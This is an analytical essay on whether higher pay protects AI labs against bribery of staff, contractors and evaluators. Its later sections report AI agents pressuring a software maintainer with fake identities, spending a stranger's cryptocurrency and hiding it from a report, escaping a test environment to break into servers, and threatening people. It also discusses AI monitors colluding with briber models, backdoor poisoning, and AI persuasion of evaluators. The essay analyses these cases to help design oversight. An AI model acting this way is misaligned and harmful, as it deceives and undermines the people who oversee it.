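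Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had screened these people. Anthropic concluded that many vendors could not have kept out even people seeking help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. It also wrote that, before April 2026, someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

Higher pay would not deter someone who takes the job for the access, like the applicants with false identities whom Anthropic mentions in its stock-market filing. Only screening or narrower access would help. A raise could even make such applicants harder to spot. Few overqualified chemists apply for a job that pays $15 an hour, so one who does stands out, but many would apply if it paid $100.

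Turning the filters off also weakened detection, because the system did not record which conversations they would have flagged. Anthropic later had one of its models search the stored conversations for harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 conversations it picked out, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

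This is reassuring about biological weapons, but it is little evidence about bribery. A contractor could have sold task descriptions or given dishonest ratings without writing anything about biology. A corrupt red-teamer would also be hard to recognise from transcripts, because asking a model for dangerous information is part of the job. By subtraction, about 378 of the flagged conversations came from contractors' red-teaming, so a sample of 30 covers about 8% of them.

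Anthropic did find misconduct on the same platforms. In April 2026, after a tip from an outsider, it confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of these, Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took model weights or customer data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

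Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports a bribe or a motive. The contractors may have been curious or wanted free use of an expensive product. Higher pay might have made them more careful about keeping their jobs. But the access had been open for several weeks before an outside tip exposed them, so their risk of detection had probably been low.

Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, overlooked these workers. The company now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also now thinks similar problems are more likely to exist elsewhere without its knowledge. The disclosures count partly in Anthropic's favour, because a developer that has reported nothing may have safer contractors or may not have looked for problems.

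A briber also might not always need twenty labelers, because a few may be enough to influence a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A labeler who writes one example every 15 minutes could produce 250 in just over two weeks, working the hours typical of the American survey. The research concerned documents in training data and models much smaller than today's best, so the number may not apply to labelers' work. Reviewers might also catch the examples.

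### What companies say they do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired people from US intelligence agencies. Constantin reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that some of Anthropic's recruits work in "internal risk" roles and monitor the company's own staff. In August 2025, OpenAI hired a former FBI agent with nearly 24 years' service to run its corporate security. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and closed-off spaces in its offices, and it keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Most Meta employees cannot enter the building that houses the company's most advanced AI laboratory, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

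Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The site ai.rud.is lists ten protections that the Risk Report describes for model weights, including limits on how much data can leave the network, central monitoring for unusual activity, and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Neither list includes pay, though Anthropic may still regard its salaries as some protection against bribery.

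The approval rule could reduce the risk of bribery more than a large raise. If one engineer in ten would accept a particular bribe, a briber who needs only one engineer succeeds with one approach in ten. If the briber needs two and can't tell in advance who is corruptible, about one pair in a hundred would accept, and two people have the chance to report the offer. To match this through pay alone, the company would have to raise salaries until only one engineer in a hundred would accept. The rule is less effective if the two approvers are close friends or if one signs whatever the other sends, and it doesn't stop anyone from repeating what they hear in a meeting.

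According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its protections to guard against criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic added that no leading developer currently meets the higher standard of guarding against those two groups as well. The safeguards therefore offer the least assurance against the people a foreign state would pay most to corrupt.

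Logging has gaps too. The Risk Report describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI, and learned of the incident only because a second agent, started by the first, deleted a large number of other jobs. The company believes this was an accident but has no record to confirm it. An employee copying files for a briber would avoid deleting anything, and so might not be noticed.

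OpenAI employees had complained about security well before the recorder incident. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Anyone who could read the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

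Alfozan allegedly used this openness. According to a court filing that Reuters reported, he used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives would probably meet Saudi ministers.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main store does not contain model weights. One person told Reuters that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. The five people's account is anonymous and partly concerns the past, so it is better evidence of what staff feared than of how easily someone could steal from OpenAI today.

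Broad access also makes pay a more expensive protection. If 1,000 engineers can read a valuable secret, paying each of them a premium of $200,000 a year costs $200 million annually. If only 20 of them need it, restricting access to those 20 cuts the cost to $4 million and leaves a briber with far fewer people to approach. But restrictions slow down work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense.

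### Where a raise would add least

Laboratory engineers are already paid well, and the known temptations are larger than their pay. Ding had the prospect of owning part of a company, and Alfozan had an invitation to join a national AI project. A 10% raise would do little to offset either. It could help against smaller bribes, such as the $25,000 that hackers claimed to have offered the CrowdStrike insider, but an engineer who is reasonably likely to be caught already risks losing far more than that in salary. These companies would probably gain more from checking what departing employees copy and limiting who can see each project.

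Government evaluators are in between. A raise could matter more to them because their salaries are lower, particularly if they feel unfairly treated, but only a very large raise would bring them close to what AI labs pay.

Pay and screening are weakest among ordinary labelers who work through vendors. Some vendors, such as Mercor, check the people they hire, but Anthropic's findings suggest that many were much less careful, at least until April 2026.

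Screening these workers more thoroughly looks cheaper than raising their pay. If a thorough background check cost $200, an invented but plausible figure, checking 50,000 people would cost $10 million, plus the cost of checking their replacements. Raising their pay by $1 an hour would cost about $75 million a year if they all worked 29 hours a week, as was typical in the American survey.

For a labeler with A = 1, that raise is a premium of $1,508 a year. It deters bribes of up to about $168 if the probability of detection is 0.1, and up to $1,508 if it is 0.5. Screening would catch some people who apply with bad intentions, but it would not stop an honest recruit from accepting a bribe later. A raise could help prevent that, provided the vendor also checks people's work and does not drop them after two days.

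As with TaskUs, the vendor would bear the cost, while others would get most of the benefit. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that market incentives alone will adequately protect models from tampering, and they recommend insider-threat programmes and logs that nobody can alter. A laboratory that sets minimum pay in its vendors' contracts could also set minimum screening standards in them.

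## Evidence on whether AI systems could bribe, persuade or threaten their overseers

The bribers in the cases so far were all people, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI system bribing a person who oversees it. As with human bribers, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, have also had the means to try for only a short time. But several of the steps a bribe would require have already happened separately.

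The closest known case occurred in July 2026, during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The agent had open internet access, and the institute had switched off some safety filters. It tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, whose maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

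The agent's plan depended on one person's approval, just as a model's release can depend on an evaluator's, although the maintainer was not supervising the agent and the institute reports no offer of money. Agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 test runs. The institute says it does not know whether the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution.

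### Access to money

Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (October 2026) that an OpenAI model ran out of funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Test currency normally has no market value, so the model could not have bribed anyone with it. The omission matters more, because an employer that relies on an agent's own account of its spending might miss a payment to a staff member.

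An Anthropic model also tried to obtain funds, apparently during one of the security incidents that the company disclosed in July 2026. In a letter that September, US congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained how the model tried to do this or how close it came to succeeding. Anthropic said that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months.

AI agents may not need to steal money to pay bribes, since some people already give them a budget and tell them to make money. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and agents under financial pressure often chose harmful ways to recover their losses. The simulation did not test bribery, but an agent allowed to pay contractors could disguise a bribe as payment for an ordinary invoice.

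The no-bribe condition applies unchanged to a cash bribe from an AI system, because an employee who is caught loses the same job whoever sent the money. In the earlier examples with a detection probability of 0.1, a briber had to offer more than about $111,000 to the evaluator, but only about $168 to a labeler paid an extra $1 an hour. An AI agent with a modest budget could afford to bribe the labeler.

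An AI system could easily make thousands of offers, but anyone who receives one could report it. If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that nobody reports is 36% after 20 offers and less than 1% after 100. An offer made in a work conversation also leaves a transcript, whereas a human briber can arrange to talk somewhere unrecorded. Bribery by an AI system may therefore be easier to detect, provided that somebody reads the transcripts.

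### Persuasion in experiments

An AI system that cannot pay its overseers might still persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders in one experiment included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

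Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters were still less persuasive after being coached with the AI system that had beaten them. The difference disappeared only when the researchers made the AI system write as briefly and slowly as a human.

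The unrestricted systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation compared with 12 for the restricted systems. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly failed to tell them apart. An evaluator who reads a model's long defence of its own behaviour could have the same difficulty.

In another of the experiments, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence. People therefore gave up money without getting anything in return, although the amounts were small.

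Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and their effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But an evaluator could sign a safety report the same afternoon as being persuaded, before the effect faded.

In these experiments, the experts tried to persuade online survey participants earning about £12 an hour, who resemble labelers more than senior evaluators. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a machine, whereas an evaluator knows this and may expect to be misled.

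Covert persuasion was much less effective in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

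Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably overstate the political danger of persuasive chatbots, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Their result is less reassuring about evaluators, because their job includes asking models about safety, which gives the models many more chances to persuade them.

Persuasion on this scale has also been hard to find outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuasion worked this well in practice, political campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible results. But influence over a few evaluators would be much less visible than influence over an election.

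### Influence that does not feel like a bribe

In the experiment most relevant to evaluators, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with the help of an AI agent and recommend whether to expand or end a programme. Four of the analytical decisions had two defensible answers. For each one, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge.

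They chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both answers were reasonable, so the analysts lost little by agreeing, and they might have resisted a bad argument. The agent's stance on the final recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But safety evaluations involve many similar choices, such as how many attempts to give a model before concluding that it lacks an ability. An agent that favoured the lenient answer each time could change an evaluation's result without persuading anybody to lie.

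People can also follow bad advice from a chatbot. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers paid to persuade had a significantly smaller effect.

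The wage argument does not apply to an evaluator who has been misled in this way. There is no bribe, so the no-bribe condition holds at any salary, but the laboratory still gets a bad report. Employers also rarely dismiss people for an honest mistake, so the evaluator is unlikely to lose the wage premium. Higher pay might help indirectly by attracting people who are harder to fool, although the analysts who followed the coin flips were also professionals.

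Warnings may help more, and they cost almost nothing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots were less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues studied when people knew the chatbots intended to persuade them. But in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice, so a laboratory should not rely on a warning alone.

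Attachment could have a similar effect. An evaluator who has worked with a model for months may grow fond of it and hesitate to recommend retraining or retiring it. Like an ideological leaker, this person acts out of conviction and has received nothing that the employer could outbid.

A promise of future benefits is closer to a bribe. Suppose a model offers an evaluator $50 million later for a favourable report, and the evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance of receiving it. On the theory's usual assumptions, the promise is worth $500,000, and the evaluator would still have it if caught and dismissed. A premium of $200,000 a year with A = 5 is just enough to deter this if the detection probability is 0.5, and far too little if it is 0.1.

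The model could also use persuasion to make the promise more valuable. If it convinced the evaluator that the chance of being paid was 2%, the promise would be worth $1 million, and the employer would have to double the premium. Because the bribe would be only a promise, investigators would have no payment to trace.

### Threats

In simulations, models have threatened people whose decisions conflicted with the models' goals. Outside simulations, The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* mentions an AI system that ran a smear campaign against a software developer who had refused to accept AI-written code. A human was at least partly behind the campaign.

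A threat requires no money, so a higher salary cannot make it unaffordable. A larger pay premium can even make a threat to get somebody dismissed more effective, as the earlier inequality for threats showed. An AI assistant with access to an employee's messages might find an old offence and threaten to reveal it. A company can weaken such threats by limiting what its assistants can read.

### When an AI system helps with monitoring

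AI systems can also raise the chance of detection, because they can read every access log and every labeler's answers, which no team of investigators could do. This greatly strengthens the wage argument. If an AI monitor catches 40% of bribe-takers and human colleagues catch 10% of the rest, the detection probability is 0.46, and a premium of $200,000 with A = 5 deters bribes of up to about $852,000.

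If the briber is the AI monitor itself, or another system working with it, the monitor can fail to raise the alarm. The detection probability then falls to 0.1, and the same premium deters bribes only up to $111,000. If the company had also cut back its human checks because the monitor seemed reliable, so that colleagues caught only 2% of bribes, the limit would fall to about $20,000 with no change in the evaluator's salary.

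Some evidence suggests that agents can work together without permission. In the AI Security Institute's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. Agents also hide what they do. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and classifies 25 of them as involving both overreach and deception.

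The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that companies typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, and warns that some of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The paper is about monitoring AI systems rather than staff, but a company that uses AI to watch its evaluators could reduce the risk of collusion between the monitor and the model being tested by using models from different developers and having people check a random sample of the cases the monitor clears.

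### How much pay still matters

Arguably, pay is nearly irrelevant to this problem. The analysts followed their agent without receiving anything, and an AI system that can influence evaluators without paying them has little reason to bribe them. Threats and promises are also easy for the system to make, and a large wage premium may not stop either.

But persuasion probably has limits. The maintainer in the AI Security Institute's case resisted pressure from several fake identities. Moving somebody's opinion by 13 points on a 100-point scale is also very different from getting them to copy model weights or falsify a test result. People who do those things know they are breaking the rules, and most would presumably want something in return. If an AI system has to pay for their help, the wage premium matters again.

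Higher pay therefore seems most useful for preventing deliberate misconduct by people whom a small sum could tempt, mainly labelers and other badly paid contractors. A modest raise, combined with checks on their work, could prevent an AI agent with a few hundred dollars from bribing them. For laboratory evaluators, a further raise would do little about the more likely danger that they trust a model's arguments too readily.

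A laboratory could test this by randomly assigning a lenient or strict stance to the AI assistants its evaluators use on practice cases, then recording how often evaluators at different pay levels follow the assistant. If the best-paid evaluators followed it as often as the others did, money for further raises would be better spent on a second evaluator who works without an assistant.

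## Pay in shares, deferred pay and independence from the employer

AI laboratories pay their staff largely in shares that vest over several years. Staff who are dismissed lose their unvested shares, much as they would forfeit Becker and Stigler's bond. This can deter them from taking bribes, but it can also deter them from reporting a dangerous model, because the company can dismiss them for either.

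### Unvested shares as a bond

Suppose an evaluator receives shares worth $1.6 million, and a quarter of them vest at the end of each year. Let U be the value of the shares that have not yet vested. If detection costs the evaluator both those shares and the bribe, the largest bribe the shares can deter is

b = Up/(1 − p).

| Years since the grant | Unvested shares | Largest bribe deterred at p = 0.1 | Largest bribe deterred at p = 0.5 |
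|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.6 million | $178,000 | $1.6 million |
| 1 | $1.2 million | $133,000 | $1.2 million |
| 2 | $800,000 | $89,000 | $800,000 |
| 3 | $400,000 | $44,000 | $400,000 |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A fall in the share price also weakens the deterrent. If the price halves after two years, the evaluator has only $400,000 at stake.

Becker and Stigler's bond keeps its value until retirement, but a bond made of unvested shares runs out after four years unless the company grants more. If the evaluator receives another $400,000 of shares every year on the same schedule, $1 million will still be unvested after the fourth year.

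The table also overstates the penalty for many employees, because unvested shares are partly pay for work they have not done yet. An evaluator dismissed after two years loses $800,000 in unvested shares, but would have had to work two more years to receive them. If a competitor would grant $600,000 of shares for those two years, the net loss is $200,000.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Before a company lists, its staff can usually sell shares only when the company allows it. Anthropic's staff could sell on the open market after the company listed in November 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. That limit was 10% of the group's restricted holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines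 Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). More shares become available in stages over the following year.

These restrictions, known as a lock-up, only delay sales. An employee who loses the job normally keeps any vested shares, so locked-up shares do not work as a bond.

After a listing, the bond's value also changes with the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30. Unvested shares worth $1.6 million at the opening price were worth about $1.27 million at that close. Employees of the chip company Cerebras who kept their shares after its listing also lost money, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

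Selling shares gives employees savings to live on, so the threat of dismissal may deter them less. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raises the possibility that many will leave, which would weaken this deterrent further. But someone who has just sold $5 million of shares can more easily afford to refuse a bribe or resign in protest.

A stock market listing probably also gives more people a reason to bribe staff. A trader who learns that a model has failed its safety tests could bet against the company's shares before the news comes out. The trader needs only a short message from an evaluator, which is much harder to detect than the theft of model weights.

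### When high pay discourages honest reports

Suppose the evaluator holds $1.6 million of unvested shares and $2.4 million of vested shares, and finds a dangerous ability in a model. An honest report would delay the release and lower the share price by 10%, and there is a 20% chance that annoyed managers would find a reason to dismiss the evaluator.

The fall in the share price costs the evaluator $400,000 whatever the managers do. If dismissed, the evaluator would also lose the remaining $1.44 million of unvested shares, an expected loss of $288,000 given the probability of dismissal. Reporting honestly therefore costs the evaluator an expected $688,000. The evaluator has the same financial reason to stay silent as if somebody had offered a $688,000 bribe.

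An evaluator with $4 million in shares could avoid this loss without lying, by unconsciously leaning towards the lenient side of each judgement call.

Some people who work on AI safety therefore argue that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. They worry that the people responsible for raising the alarm would lose money if the company stopped building or releasing models. Cash removes the loss from a falling share price but not the fear of dismissal.

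A large laboratory could afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. Anthropic's share awards average about $830,000 a year per employee, so replacing them with cash for 50 evaluators would cost about $42 million a year. The company has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Deciding who counts as an evaluator would be harder, since many researchers contribute to a release decision. Moving between evaluation and other work would also mean a change in pay.

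The main objection is that evaluators with shares are more convincing when they raise an alarm. Colleagues know that the warning is costing the evaluator money, and may respect it more from someone who is paid like everybody else. The usual answer is that a company should measure risk objectively and decide in advance what to do about each result, so a warning's effect should not depend on how much the evaluator stands to lose. Defenders of shares reply that no company's process works that well yet.

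In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Evaluators paid in shares flag 40 of the dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones, while evaluators paid in cash flag 80 and 45. An alarm from the share-paid group is more convincing, because it is right 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the cash-paid group. But the share-paid group misses 60 dangerous models and the cash-paid group only 20. A company can recheck every alarm and find most of the false ones, whereas it may never look again at a model that passed. That favours cash if shares make evaluators more reluctant to report, which nobody seems to have measured.

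### OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on control of future superhuman AI, left the same week. Many other safety staff had also left recently, according to *openai exodus*, and Leike said that OpenAI had become increasingly hostile to safety.

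Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left earlier, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. His willingness to give it up made his warnings more convincing, as defenders of shares would predict. But most people would hesitate to risk that much, and the public could not know how many had signed and kept quiet.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the terms. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so and carried his signature. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise.

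In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *more openai researchers slam company on safety call for right to warn*. The signatories asked companies not to withhold vested pay as punishment for criticism about risk, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI pointed to its existing anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

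*OpenAI #8* describes a dispute from the same year over a memo about security that Leopold Aschenbrenner had sent to OpenAI's board after a major incident. He says that he received an official warning for the memo, and that OpenAI later told him it was the reason he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is right, the company punished an employee for drawing attention to the risk of espionage.

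### The dismissals of autumn 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

Two of them had worked on the investigation of an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluation group METR to investigate, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking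 to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that they had followed the working norms of the time. They said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI would go back on a recent safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

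OpenAI denied this. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It called their conduct a breach of trust but did not describe it in detail.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, or its high pay will not deter leaks. But OpenAI itself investigated the three, judged them and decided how much to disclose. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI laboratories alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents.

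Even a justified dismissal can discourage honest reports if colleagues do not understand the reason for it. It may also make bribery harder to detect, because people afraid of breaking an unclear rule may avoid discussing suspicious behaviour with anyone.

### Cash, pensions and an outside trustee

An employer could keep a deterrent against bribery while making honest reports less costly. The table below compares four ways to put $1.6 million at stake, each with a 20% chance of dismissal after an honest report.

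| Form of pay | Largest bribe deterred at p = 0.5 | Expected cost of an honest report |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares, with $2.4 million more already vested | $1.6 million | $688,000 |
| Cash premium of $320,000 a year, with A = 5 | $1.6 million | $320,000 |
| Deferred cash that the employer can withhold | $1.6 million | $320,000 |
| Deferred cash that only an outside trustee can withhold | $1.6 million | $0 |

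A cash premium is the simplest choice, but it deters less as the employee's departure approaches. Deferred cash avoids this problem if the employer withholds it until some time after the employee leaves.

In the last row, an independent trustee holds the money and withholds it only after proof of corruption. An evaluator dismissed for an unwelcome report would still receive the money but lose their salary. The trustee would probably demand stronger evidence than an employer would. If that lowered the chance of losing the money from 0.5 to 0.3, the largest bribe deterred would fall to about $686,000.

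Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees can elect a majority of the board. A similar body could hold evaluators' deferred pay. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so a trustee for evaluators' pay would need stronger protection.

A pension could serve the same purpose, but existing pensions are often weak security against misconduct. US federal employees convicted of ordinary bribery generally keep the pension they have earned, because the law revokes it mainly for crimes such as treason and espionage. A government evaluator might therefore lose their pension for selling model weights to a foreign state but keep it after taking a bribe from a developer.

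Deferred pay is a poor fit for labelers, who need their wages now and may work on a project for only a few days. A small bonus for finishing a project might deter the smallest bribes, but a vendor that can cancel the bonus at will could use it to silence complaints about pay or the work.

### Legal protection for people who report

Whistleblower laws are meant to lower the chance of dismissal after an honest report. If a law cut that chance from 20% to 5%, the expected cost of reporting would fall from $320,000 to $80,000 for the evaluator with a cash premium. It would fall only from $688,000 to $472,000 for the evaluator with shares, because the law would not prevent the share price from dropping.

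California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks at frontier AI developers. They can report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager without retaliation. The law covers many evaluators but not most labelers, who work for vendors.

Anthropic's listing also gives its staff protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The Act could protect an evaluator who believes the company has misled investors about a model's safety, but probably not one who simply thinks a model is too dangerous to release.

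### Evaluators who work for someone else

Government evaluators do not lose their jobs or shares when an AI company dislikes their findings. But they earn far less than AI company staff, and many could later work for the companies they test. Suppose a job at one of these companies would pay an evaluator $200,000 a year more for five years, or $1 million in total. A lenient report that raised the chance of getting that job by ten percentage points would be worth $100,000 to the evaluator on average. The company would not have to promise anything, so investigators would find no bribe.

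The hope of a job at a laboratory could also encourage evaluators to do good work, since a laboratory may want to hire someone who found a flaw that everyone else missed. People do move between laboratories and evaluation organisations. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group. Preventing all such moves would deprive governments of expertise.

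US law forbids federal employees to work on matters that affect their own financial interests or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. The rule about negotiations does not apply to someone who merely hopes for an offer. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, but they can usually take a job with that company.

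Independent groups such as METR have a different weakness, which is that a company can stop giving them access after a harsh report. Losing access could hurt them as much as dismissal hurts an employee.

Several current proposals would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI has promised to admit third-party safety monitors, and the three dismissed researchers urged it to keep that promise. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if its competitors do not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would have the government place its own evaluators in these companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

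Evaluators embedded in an AI company would see more than outsiders do, including any evidence that the company's staff had hidden a result. But they would spend every day with the people they are checking, and might come to share those people's views or hope to work for the company. Their independence would depend largely on who pays them and who can remove them. If the company pays them or can remove them, they face much the same pressure as its employees.

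A government could pay evaluators itself, forbid them to own shares in AI companies, and bar them from working for the company they evaluated for two years after they leave. To keep the job attractive, it could compensate them for the delay. An evaluator who earns $190,000 and could earn $350,000 at the company would need $320,000 to cover the difference over two years. If ten evaluators left each year, this would cost $3.2 million a year.
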